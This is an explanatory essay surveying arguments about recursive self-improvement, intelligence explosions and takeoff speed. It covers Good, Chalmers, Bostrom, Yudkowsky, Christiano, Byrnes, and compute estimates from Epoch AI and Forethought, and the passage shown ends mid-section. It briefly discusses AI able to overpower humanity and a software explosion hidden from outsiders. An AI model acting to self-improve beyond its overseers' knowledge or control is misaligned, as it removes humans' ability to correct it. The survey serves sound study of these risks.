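# Self-improving AI and the intelligence explosion: the arguments for and against a fast takeoff

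## What recursive self-improvement and takeoff mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or its successors, and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. If this feedback were strong enough, years of AI progress would take months or less, an acceleration called an intelligence explosion. Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Estimates of how long it would take range from minutes to centuries, partly because people disagree and partly because they use the same words for different things.

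### Good's argument

The idea in its modern form comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave most of his attention to a theory of how brains work, and his guess that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" has aged well. The passage that people remember is only a few sentences long. As premises and conclusion it runs:

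1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

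Step 3 needs a small fix, because a machine that designs machines better than people do might not be able to design one better than itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) adds the premise that people built the first ultraintelligent machine. If that machine designs machines better than people do, it can design one better than the best machine people can build, and so better than itself.

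The step from 3 to 4 is the one Good left unproved. A machine could build a better machine, but the gain could be tiny or take thirty years. For an explosion, each improvement has to make the next one easier or quicker, by enough to offset whatever is making it harder. This step assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising place to attack. In his example, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Starting from 100, intelligence rises to 110, 115.5 and 118.4, then levels off at about 121. There is no explosion, even though every machine is better than its designer, as step 3 requires.

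The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems need not be better designers. Chalmers responds partly by weakening the thesis. A hundred steps within one type of system might be enough, if together they reached superintelligence, which he places as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument could also rest on programming ability instead of a single quantity called intelligence, as long as better programmers can create still better ones and programming ability correlates with the other abilities people care about. This weaker premise is much easier to believe, though it still needs evidence.

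Good's argument also includes no timescale. Chalmers gets one by adding the premise that the systems will run on hardware much faster than ours. Even then, he commits only to "within decades" for the final stage, though he allows that "within years" would not be unreasonable. Good wrongly expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. That error should lower confidence in forecasts of this kind more than in the mechanism he described.

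### Assistance, automation, self-rewriting and the accelerating loop

Four different things go under the name of self-improving AI, and people often cite evidence for one as if it were evidence for another.

AI that assists researchers speeds up parts of their work but leaves them in charge. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of these feedback loops, cites early examples from 2016, when researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, and from 2022, when they used it to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's running time. Such assistance feeds back into further progress, but the effect can be very weak. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of Google making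 its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast.

AI that fully automates research picks the ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments and decides what to try next. Even full automation does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. If a laboratory replaced its researchers with systems that did the same work three times as fast, and nothing else changed, its rate of progress would triple and then stay constant.

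A self-rewriting system modifies its own files. This doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because the system might make one small improvement and then find no more. An explosion also doesn't require self-rewriting, because a system that never modifies its own files could build a better successor, which could then build a better one still.

In an accelerating loop, the improved system contributes enough to the next improvement that the gains grow or arrive faster. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's further improvement comes mostly from its own actions rather than the work of others. In the Google example, the company would approach crossover only if its products provided most of what its employees need to do their jobs.

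People use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it to almost this whole range, from people doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. In that sense, a company can truthfully announce that it is practising recursive self-improvement without implying that an intelligence explosion is near.

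Cycles in which tools improve other tools also contribute routinely to economic growth. The economist Robin Hanson pointed this out in 2008, in an exchange with Yudkowsky that was later collected as a book. He wrote that short, strong cycles sometimes produce a burst of mutual improvement, but that these bursts usually run out quickly. Anyone who expects an explosion from AI has to explain why AI's cycle of self-improvement would keep going when most others did not.

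### What there is to improve

A modern AI system is built around a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, first in a long and expensive stage on huge quantities of text and other data (pretraining), then in shorter stages that adapt the network for particular uses (fine-tuning). The trained network is called the model. An ordinary program, often called a harness, gives the model instructions, tools and memory and controls when the model runs again. All of this runs on specialised chips.

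An AI system could work on any of these layers. It could find better algorithms, such as a better network design or training procedure. It could improve the training data by filtering out bad text or by setting problems whose answers a program can check. Changes to the harness are the easiest to try because they don't require training a new model. Better chip designs can use existing manufacturing processes, but someone still has to make the chips. Increasing chip production requires new equipment and factories.

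Compute is the computing power used to train AI models, run them, or test ideas about them. Training compute is used once per model, to adjust its weights, while inference compute is used every time the finished model produces an answer. Algorithmic progress means getting more out of the same compute. If a new method reaches last year's performance with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled, and the laboratory can either use less compute or put the saving into a stronger model.

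Efficiency gains matter because they can turn directly into more research labour. Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher. If those copies find a way to halve the computing power each one needs, the company can run 20,000 on the same chips, and the 20,000 can look for the next saving. This is the basic idea of a software intelligence explosion, which is driven by better algorithms and training methods alone, on a fixed stock of chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a model of this kind describes a labour explosion, which produces more workers but not cleverer ones. It treats the model as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

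*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, sorts the possible improvements into three feedback loops: software, chip technology and chip production. Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first, which has the shortest delay, roughly the time it takes to train a new model. It expects chip production to come last, with the longest delay, because it means building new factories. If software alone can't sustain the acceleration, software and chip technology together still might. If those two can't, all three might, which Forethought calls a full-stack explosion.

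Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate* puts the odds that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These numbers rest on qualitative reasons, so they are best read as informed judgement. Chip production, the loop rated most likely to keep accelerating, is also the slowest to go around, so a person could be quite confident that AI progress will accelerate but quite doubtful that it will do so within a year.

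### How long, how smooth, and how local

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely because he expected a lot of effort to go into improving the AI and improvement to be fairly easy. In the extreme case, the takeoff would finish overnight, before anyone outside the project could respond.

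Cotton-Barratt and Ord draw the lines differently. They call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades, so a six-month takeoff is moderate for Bostrom and fast for them. They also allow the takeoff to end either when an AI system far exceeds people in almost all areas or when AI does almost all economically productive work. These two points could be years apart, since a system might be able to do a job long before anyone has built the machines or changed the rules that would let it. Stating the length of a takeoff is therefore more useful than calling it fast or slow.

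The length of a takeoff matters mainly because a longer one gives people more time to notice mistakes. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, says in its textbook that in a slow takeoff, people who find problems with their safety methods can adjust them before the systems become much more powerful. "Slow" is relative, since the textbook suggests that economic output might grow by 10–30% a year in such a takeoff before accelerating further.

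Whether a takeoff has jumps is a separate question from how fast it is. In a continuous takeoff, each system is somewhat better than the one before, and people see weaker versions of an ability before they see the strong one. In a discontinuous takeoff, a single step, perhaps one missing insight, makes a system far better than its predecessors. A continuous takeoff can still be fast. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, far above anything on record for the world economy, and growth can be faster still after that under his definition. The definition only rules out a jump from ordinary growth straight to doubling within a year.

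A takeoff can also be local or widespread. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk and Hanson's opponent in the 2008 debate, expected a *local* increase in capability, in which one system pulls far ahead of everything else. The alternative is that improvements spread among many companies, suppliers and customers, so that AI systems and the economy around them speed up together and no single project gets far in front. A takeoff can be fast, discontinuous or local without being all three, although the three often appear together. For example, one project could gain a commanding lead smoothly over ten years, or a whole industry could go through a takeoff in eight months with its members roughly level throughout.

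### Three shapes of growth

The table gives an example of each of the growth patterns discussed most often in this debate, assuming that a single number could represent AI capability.

| Shape of growth | Capability | Year in which it reaches each value |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Faster than exponential | 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Singular | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 0, 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 |

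In the exponential row, capability doubles every year. In the faster-than-exponential row, it squares every year, so it soon becomes enormous but stays finite at every date. The singular row has the same values as the exponential one, but each doubling takes half as long as the last, so capability would pass every finite level before the end of year 4.

That last row is an old example, whose mechanism the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years. If AI systems did the research behind the doublings and ran on the faster computers, each doubling would halve the wait for the next. This wait is the generation time, the time from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that singular growth is impossible unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

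Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics forbid it, and people who use singular curves generally mean that the curve fits for a while, possibly across a very wide range of capability, before something stops the growth. The shape of the curve also doesn't determine how long a takeoff lasts. Exponential growth that doubles capability every day multiplies it about a thousandfold in ten days, whereas a singular curve whose first doubling takes forty years leaves people decades to prepare.

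The shape of the growth curve also depends on the unit of measurement. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for chess players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. General intelligence has no agreed scale, which is one reason many economic models of takeoff track the efficiency of AI software instead.

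## The case for a takeoff within hours or weeks

Good's argument would work just as well if the takeoff lasted forty years. For it to last only weeks or hours, each round of improvement has to make the AI capable enough to achieve the next, and the AI has to get through the rounds without waiting for slow things like new chip factories. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether each round would enable the next, but the case for a fast takeoff depends at least as much on whether the AI can avoid these delays.

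### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers breaks the argument into three premises, all of which assume that nothing gets in the way:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, within centuries.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, superintelligence will follow within decades.

The things that might get in the way include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. Better AI being too hard to design doesn't count as one of them, because that would make a premise false.

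Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to get intelligent behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

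Premise 2 depends on how people build the AI. Some methods can't take it beyond human level. Improving a brain simulation, for instance, makes it a more faithful copy of the same person but doesn't make it cleverer. Chalmers thinks ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution can go further, because people can usually improve a program or a learning procedure that already works. Today's AI comes from machine learning, one of the methods he thinks can go beyond human level.

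Premise 3 is Good's explosion, and Chalmers argues for it by induction. He starts with the first AI more intelligent than any human and calls the gap between it and its maker δ. If every system can build a successor that is ahead of it by at least δ, the chain never stops. This requires the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligence. To keep the steps from adding up to very little, he suggests treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times.

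Under those stipulations, if each system is 10% more intelligent than its maker, reaching 100 times human level takes 49 generations. That is about four years at a month per generation, seven weeks at a day, and two days at an hour. The proportionality thesis could be exactly true in all three cases, because it does not specify how long a generation takes.

Chalmers fills the gap with faster hardware. In his most dramatic example, intelligence rises by 10% each time speed doubles on Solomonoff's schedule. But the first doubling takes two years, so even this takeoff would not happen overnight.

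### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom puts effort and difficulty into one relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. After crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so optimisation power grows as the system gets more intelligent.

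Suppose, to keep things simple, that the system supplies all the effort and that the effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. Then everything depends on recalcitrance:

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Rate of change proportional to | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to I | a constant | Linear |
| Stays the same | I | Exponential |
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | I² | Singular |

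A system that does all of its own research can still improve only at a slow, steady pace if the research gets harder as fast as the system gets better at it.

Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise at first for fairly ordinary reasons. As *Superintelligence 6* summarises them, a promising system attracts interest and investment, and a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. After crossover, the system also adds its own optimisation power.

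Recalcitrance might fall because a single missing insight had been blocking progress. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of Bostrom's chapter, quotes his suggestion that an AI could then jump from below human level to far above it "without even touching the intermediary rungs". Recalcitrance might also fall because of an overhang, a useful resource that the AI hasn't yet been able to exploit. Computers could be a hardware overhang, and a library that the AI has just learned to read could be a content overhang.

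The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* calls the chapter's case for faster takeoffs weak, because both overhangs seem to have been used up already and are one-off events anyway. This objection to the overhangs seems right to me, since an overhang can produce a jump but something else has to keep the growth going. The case then rests on the claim that optimisation power would increase enormously, which depends on whether more intelligent systems are proportionately better at improving AI. We can't answer that question with Bostrom's relation, which is closer to a definition than a discovery, since the only obvious way to measure recalcitrance is to divide effort by progress.

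### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats self-improvement as an investment problem. An AI uses its thinking to make itself bigger, faster or better designed, which gives it more thinking to put into further improvements. Yudkowsky calls this cognitive reinvestment and represents the return on it with k, a symbol borrowed from nuclear physics.

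In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 more, a ratio called k. The reaction doubled every two minutes, which gave Enrico Fermi's team plenty of time to shut it down. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released later, when fission products decayed. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given the same k on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

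An AI could rewrite its code or rent more computers quickly, but building new chip factories would be slow, like the delayed neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky points out that an investment returning 0.1% an hour is far better than one that multiplies your money by 100 in a year, provided you can keep reinvesting, since the hourly return compounds to more than 6,000-fold over a year. He therefore expects an AI to improve its software before it builds factories.

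If k is below 1, the gains die out, and millions of artificial geniuses accomplish little more than one. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy without runaway growth in any single system, a view Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson. Yudkowsky himself expects k to be well above 1 and the gains to be reinvested promptly. Even so, he doesn't commit to an overnight takeoff, and says that getting from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence might take "months or years, or days or seconds".

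Yudkowsky's evidence on bigger brains comes from their energy use, which in humans is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking added little to fitness, selection would favour the saving and the brain would shrink. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better brain design must have made additional brain tissue *more* worth having. This counts against the idea that every modest gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. Yudkowsky admits that it doesn't give a number for the return on extra brain tissue. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, which suggests that the return eventually levelled off, at least for hominids.

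He is more cautious about speed than his reputation suggests. A processor can run far more steps in sequence each second than a neuron, which fires only about a hundred times a second, and many discoveries have to come in sequence. But he has given up his teenage argument that computers designing faster computers would produce an explosion, because he came to expect more from better algorithms. He also accepts that fast thinkers might spend a lot of time waiting for instruments. Astronomers who worked twice as fast, for example, would mostly end up waiting for telescope time.

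He argued that an AI could avoid this wait through protein structure prediction. If it could solve that problem by thought alone, it could order custom proteins by email and soon build molecular factories. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020, but molecular factories did not follow. Structure prediction clearly wasn't the main obstacle, though a defender can say that AlphaFold is a narrow tool and that a superintelligence would do much more with it.

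The argument about population starts from a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people over the internet, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. Yudkowsky takes this to show how badly human minds combine, since the team couldn't copy its best member's skill to everyone else, as AIs could. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the example substantially.

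Yudkowsky thinks science has the same problem, because it had far more scientists between 1970 and 2010 than in the forty years before but didn't make much more progress. Whether this counts for or against a fast takeoff depends heavily on the cause. If the cause is bureaucracy and slow communication, AIs might escape it. If problems have become harder, or discoveries have to wait for earlier ones, AIs would be slowed too. Yudkowsky favours the first explanation but says that the sociology of science isn't his field.

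### The inference from human evolution

Most of Yudkowsky's confidence in a high k comes from the evolution of hominids. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout, by mutation, recombination and differential survival. If intelligence had become steadily harder to improve, each advance should have taken much longer than the last. He sees no sign of such a slowdown. Brain size appears to have grown linearly or somewhat faster, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

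Next he "folds in" the curve. If every unit of selection pressure produced the same gain in intelligence, evolution, which applied pressure at a roughly steady rate, would have raised intelligence steadily. An AI whose effort grew in proportion to its own intelligence would instead improve at a rate proportional to the level it had already reached, so its intelligence would grow exponentially. This doesn't determine how quickly it would double. Yudkowsky expects doubling to be quick because evolution is such a poor designer. He calculates that a gene that gives a 3% advantage needs about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million, and has only a 6% chance of spreading at all.

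One objection is that selection pressure may not have been constant. Once hominids began competing with their brains, selection on brains probably intensified, which could hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky concedes that the pressure increased, but replies that a mutation with a tiny advantage usually disappears, so every step must still have helped a fair amount. But a mutation spreads by increasing the number of offspring, and that increase can be large even when the gain in intelligence is small, for example if people preferred slightly cleverer mates. Yudkowsky mentions this possibility himself, and it leaves more room for diminishing returns than the rest of his argument suggests.

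It is unclear how much of the gap between people and chimpanzees comes from individual intelligence, because people also have language and writing, which let their discoveries accumulate. Perhaps hominids crossed that threshold once and no comparable gain remains. Yudkowsky answers that such a young species is unlikely to be 99% of the way across every important threshold, particularly when people can't copy skills directly from one brain to another or rewrite their own mental software. I think this is a reason to expect that minds more capable than ours are possible, but it doesn't establish how fast anything could reach that level.

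Paul Christiano raised another objection to this inference in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He argued that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to do science or build technology. Easy improvements in that ability were therefore still available, so it isn't surprising that a few simple changes could make their descendants vastly better at technology. AI developers, however, try to improve useful abilities at every stage. They should find the easy improvements as they go, so AI should become somewhat useful before it becomes enormously useful.

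This reply seriously weakens one version of the argument, which says that a small change to the brain took hominids from sticks to moon rockets, so a small change to an AI could produce a similar leap. It does much less to weaken the claim that returns weren't diminishing, because that claim is about general cognitive ability and doesn't depend on what evolution selected for.

It also slightly overstates the history. Hominids made stone tools for more than two million years, so selection must have favoured toolmaking to some extent during much of the period Yudkowsky describes. But technology changed very slowly until quite recently, then sped up sharply with little change in the brain. That fits accumulated culture better than it fits either a sudden jump in individual intelligence or no selection for technology at all.

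Whether Christiano's reply holds for AI depends on whether developers can see partial progress. His argument looks good when companies train models directly on programming and mathematics and sell the results, because even a slight improvement at either is immediately valuable. It fails if some crucial ingredient is worthless until all of it is in place, since developers then can't reach it by making slightly better products. A takeoff lasting hours or days needs such an ingredient, or a large stock of resources that a modest improvement would suddenly make available.

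### Spare hardware waiting for a better algorithm

A hardware overhang exists when the world has far more computing power than a good AI would need, and lacks only a good algorithm to run on it. Once someone finds the algorithm, they can use it immediately on existing chips. If the new algorithm needs a thousandth of the compute per copy, a data centre that ran 1,000 AI researchers yesterday can run a million today.

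Yudkowsky suggests a version that needs no new algorithm. A group gets encouraging results from a self-improving system, then runs it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. The extra hardware raises the return on every other improvement, and k rises from below 1 to above 1. He says there is very little way to estimate how likely this is.

For either version to happen overnight, the gain has to be large and arrive nearly all at once, and the system has to run well on existing chips and get access to them. The million researchers also have to achieve something useful together before they run out of ideas that don't need long experiments.

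The leading projects no longer leave much hardware idle. They train on very large clusters and use much of the rest to serve customers, which supports the guide's view that the old hardware overhang is gone. But chips already in use can be reassigned, and a more efficient algorithm frees some of them by doing the same work with less hardware. Yudkowsky even warns that starting with a slow AI on vast amounts of hardware might not give people more time, because there would be more to gain from fixing its algorithms.

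Training is a bigger obstacle. A better network design helps only after someone trains a new model with it. If that takes three months, a laboratory can't fit 49 generations into a week, however clever its AI researchers are. With present methods, an overnight takeoff would have to come from changes that don't need a long training run, such as more efficient code for running the model, a better harness or a short round of fine-tuning. It is doubtful that these could take a system from human level to far beyond it, since most of what a model can do comes from its training.

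The clusters built for huge training runs would speed up a takeoff that used a much more efficient training method, even though dependence on such runs slows a takeoff that uses today's methods. If a new method needed a thousandth of the compute, a run that used to take 100 days could finish in about two and a half hours on the same cluster, provided the work still divided neatly among the chips.

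### A new paradigm that needs little further research

The AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes expects such a replacement. He thinks large language models will never reach superintelligence, and that somebody will eventually find a different and much simpler kind of learning algorithm that does. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defends the old picture of a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence very quickly. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff.)

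Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of roughly 100 million repeating units, and he thinks it is more or less one algorithm that learns from scratch. The instructions for the whole brain fit in a fairly small genome. With that one design, people invented farming, computers and rockets, although evolution had not prepared them for any of these. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so an important learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

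From there he draws two unusually bold estimates. Training a human-level system from scratch might take a single gaming graphics card instead of a data centre. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, getting it to superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast scenario in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

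Byrnes's takeoff therefore doesn't need recursive self-improvement. Thirty people could do 30 person-years of work in a year without AI help, and if the work required is near the bottom of his range, they would finish in days or weeks. If the early systems could do the research, 10,000 copies working at human speed would do 30 person-years of work in a little over a day. This assumes the work can be done in parallel, which is often not true of discoveries. Byrnes also expects an enormous hardware overhang, with enough chips in the world to run hundreds of millions of these systems.

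The usual objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that such breakthroughs are rare, but says they do happen. Wheeled suitcases, for example, could have arrived decades earlier than they did. He adds that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might have an elegant solution even though people have failed to find one for a very long time. Another objection is that language models will reach superintelligence first. Byrnes says they won't, but doesn't argue the point there, so anyone who disagrees with him about that has little reason to accept his timing.

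Even if the cortex runs on a simple algorithm, a sudden takeoff also requires imperfect versions of that algorithm to be nearly useless. Otherwise companies would notice them, fund them and improve them in public, as Christiano argues. The cortex is no evidence that imperfect versions would be useless. A person also needs about twenty years to become a capable adult, so an AI would have to learn roughly a thousand times as fast to get the same education in a week. Computers might manage this, but the brain is evidence only that the learning can be done with modest hardware, not that it can be done quickly.

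A fast takeoff would also tend to be local. If the leading project is a week ahead and its takeoff lasts two days, it will finish before its rivals begin. Hanson expected AI developers to share and trade their improvements. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky partly conceded this point because open-source chess programs had made faster progress that way. He still leaned towards a single winner, mostly because he expected the returns on reinvestment to outweigh everything else.

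### Whether the danger depends on the speed

Yudkowsky's case that superintelligence would be dangerous is separate from his case that it would arrive quickly. In the 2013 paper he wrote that whether a powerful AI turned out well or badly would depend on its goals, and that a sudden takeoff was not necessarily bad. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the danger arises because developers can test their safety methods only on AIs too weak to overpower humanity. The methods then have to work on the first AI that is strong enough, with no second attempt if they fail.

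That problem would exist whether the AI took a weekend or ten years to become strong enough. Extra time to learn from weaker systems would help only if the lessons applied to the dangerous one, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the systems would be similar enough for that.

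## The case for years of progress in months through automated AI research

A takeoff lasting months or a few years could start with AI that does the work of today's AI researchers at roughly today's running costs. An overnight takeoff needs something nobody has yet found, such as an algorithm that suddenly works on very little hardware. AI companies already employ thousands of people to improve AI. On this view, their research workforce would grow about a thousandfold in a short time and then keep growing, without any single program having to rewrite itself.

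### From chips to researchers

A company with enough chips to train an AI researcher also has enough to run a very large number of copies of it. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, while running it takes about two per weight for each token. If the chips are equally efficient at both jobs, a company that trains a model for three months could use the same chips over the next three months to generate three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. Leading models are trained on trillions of tokens.

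*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates how many digital workers a given stock of chips could run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, based the calculation on OpenAI and its GPT-5 model in autumn 2025 and measured the chips in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Step | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for running models | OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and uses 44% of them to run models | About 480,000 |
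| Operations per day | The chips achieve 5–30% of their peak speed | About 10²⁵ |
| Tokens per day, from hardware | GPT-5 uses 50–300 billion weights per token, at two operations per weight | 10–100 trillion |
| Tokens per day, from usage | ChatGPT sends 4 billion messages a day of 4,000 tokens each, and other customers add a quarter as much | About 20 trillion |
| Tokens per human workday | GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, and people work eight hours | 800,000 to 8 million |
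| Digital workers | 19 trillion tokens a day (the median from combining both estimates), divided by the tokens per workday | 2.4–24 million |

The estimate of tokens per workday is the least certain step. Epoch AI also based it on human thinking speed, about 380 words a minute or 240,000 tokens in a workday, which gives about 80 million workers. Combining the two approaches gives a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Even the low end is 40 times the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI estimates work at the leading AI companies.

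A year later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper with more than 20 authors, repeated the calculation with rounder numbers. It divides 10 trillion tokens a day by 500,000 tokens per workday to get 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. It follows Epoch AI's method, so the agreement between the two estimates is weak confirmation of either.

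The figure of 7 million researchers applies to a future model that is as good as a top researcher and takes about as much compute to run as GPT-5 did. GPT-5 itself can't do many parts of a researcher's job. If the future model needed 100 times as many tokens for a day's work, the figure would fall to 70,000, which is still seven times the companies' present staff. The company would also have to stop serving customers, since the calculation uses all the chips that run models.

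The other 620,000 H100-equivalents would still be available for training and experiments. Shared among 7 million AI workers, that is less than a tenth of a chip each, whereas 3,000 human researchers would have about 200 each. So a thousand times as many researchers would probably not make progress a thousand times as fast, and much of the disagreement about this kind of takeoff is about how much faster progress would be.

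The speed of each copy may matter more than the number of copies. A copy that generates 80 tokens a second, running nonstop, produces about 7 million a day. By the table's measure, that is one to nine human workdays. When discoveries have to come in sequence, adding people helps a team much less than having every member do nine days' thinking in one, at least until they have to wait for an experiment to finish.

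The automated workforce can expand itself if the copies find ways to run more copies on the same chips. Chan and colleagues argue that even the current rate of efficiency gains would multiply this workforce a hundredfold in months or years, while the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. They cite measurements showing that the price of a given level of AI performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a hundredfold gain takes between eight months and just over two years, or somewhat longer if the part of the price drop due to cheaper chips is excluded.

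### Why software goes first

Forethought's three feedback loops, in software, chip technology and chip production, differ most in how long each cycle takes. The slowest part of the software loop is the training run, which Chan and colleagues put at three months or more for the largest models. A better chip design has to be manufactured and tested, and Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips about once a year. A new chip factory usually takes several years to build and equip.

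Suppose, for illustration, that each cycle of every feedback loop doubled AI capability. In three years, software would complete 12 three-month cycles, for a gain of about 4,000-fold. Chip technology would complete three cycles, for an 8-fold gain, and a factory that took three years to build would add one doubling. Software could dominate the early part of a takeoff because its cycles are shorter, even if it isn't the easiest thing to improve.

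If software stalled, the hardware loops could still drive progress, because the AI researchers could shorten them by working on chips and on the robots that make them. A shift to hardware would also change who benefits. One company could go through a software intelligence explosion on chips it already owned, perhaps without outsiders noticing. An explosion through chip production would need factories, power stations and suppliers in many places, so it would be harder to hide and harder for one company to control. Forethought treats the distribution of power as one of the main reasons to distinguish the three types.

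### Forethought's estimate of the size

A loop that speeds up could still achieve very little before it hits a limit. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for Forethought, tried to estimate how much progress it would fit into a year. Their simulation begins when AI can replace every human researcher at a leading company, and holds the stock of chips fixed. Three uncertain numbers determine the rest:

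- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves immediately after full automation. They allow anything from 2 to 32 times.
- The returns parameter is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They allow 0.4 to 3.6, and progress speeds up only while it is above 1.
- The distance to the limits is how much more efficient software could become before physics or mathematics stopped it. They allow between 6 and 16 factors of ten.

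They ran the simulation many times with different combinations of values from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, software improvements alone produced more than three years of AI progress in less than one year. In about 20%, they produced more than ten years of progress in that time. A "year of progress" here means the progress made in a year at the recent overall rate, which includes gains from growing compute.

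The 60% includes some runs that pass the three-year mark because a huge workforce arrives, without each improvement making the next one quicker, so it isn't quite the probability that the feedback loop accelerates. If better software has supplied about half of recent progress, software has to improve at six times its normal rate for a year to deliver three years' worth of total progress. An eightfold initial speed-up, the midpoint of their range on a logarithmic scale, is enough even if the pace then stays constant. Ten years' worth of progress in one year needs about 20 times the normal rate, which requires either an initial speed-up near the top of the range or further acceleration afterwards.

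The distance to the limits is the least well supported of the three inputs. The authors estimated it by asking people how far software might improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, then having others review the guesses. One of them later accepted the criticism that the real uncertainty is much wider than the simulated range, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The probabilities also assume full automation, so they can't be used to predict when any of this might happen.

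### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, uses an earlier starting point for takeoff, the "automated coder". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this as AI so useful for software engineering that a leading company would rather lay off all its human engineers than stop using it. People might still choose the experiments at that point. The takeoff then continues to AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and finally to superintelligence, which the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI much better than the best people at those tasks.

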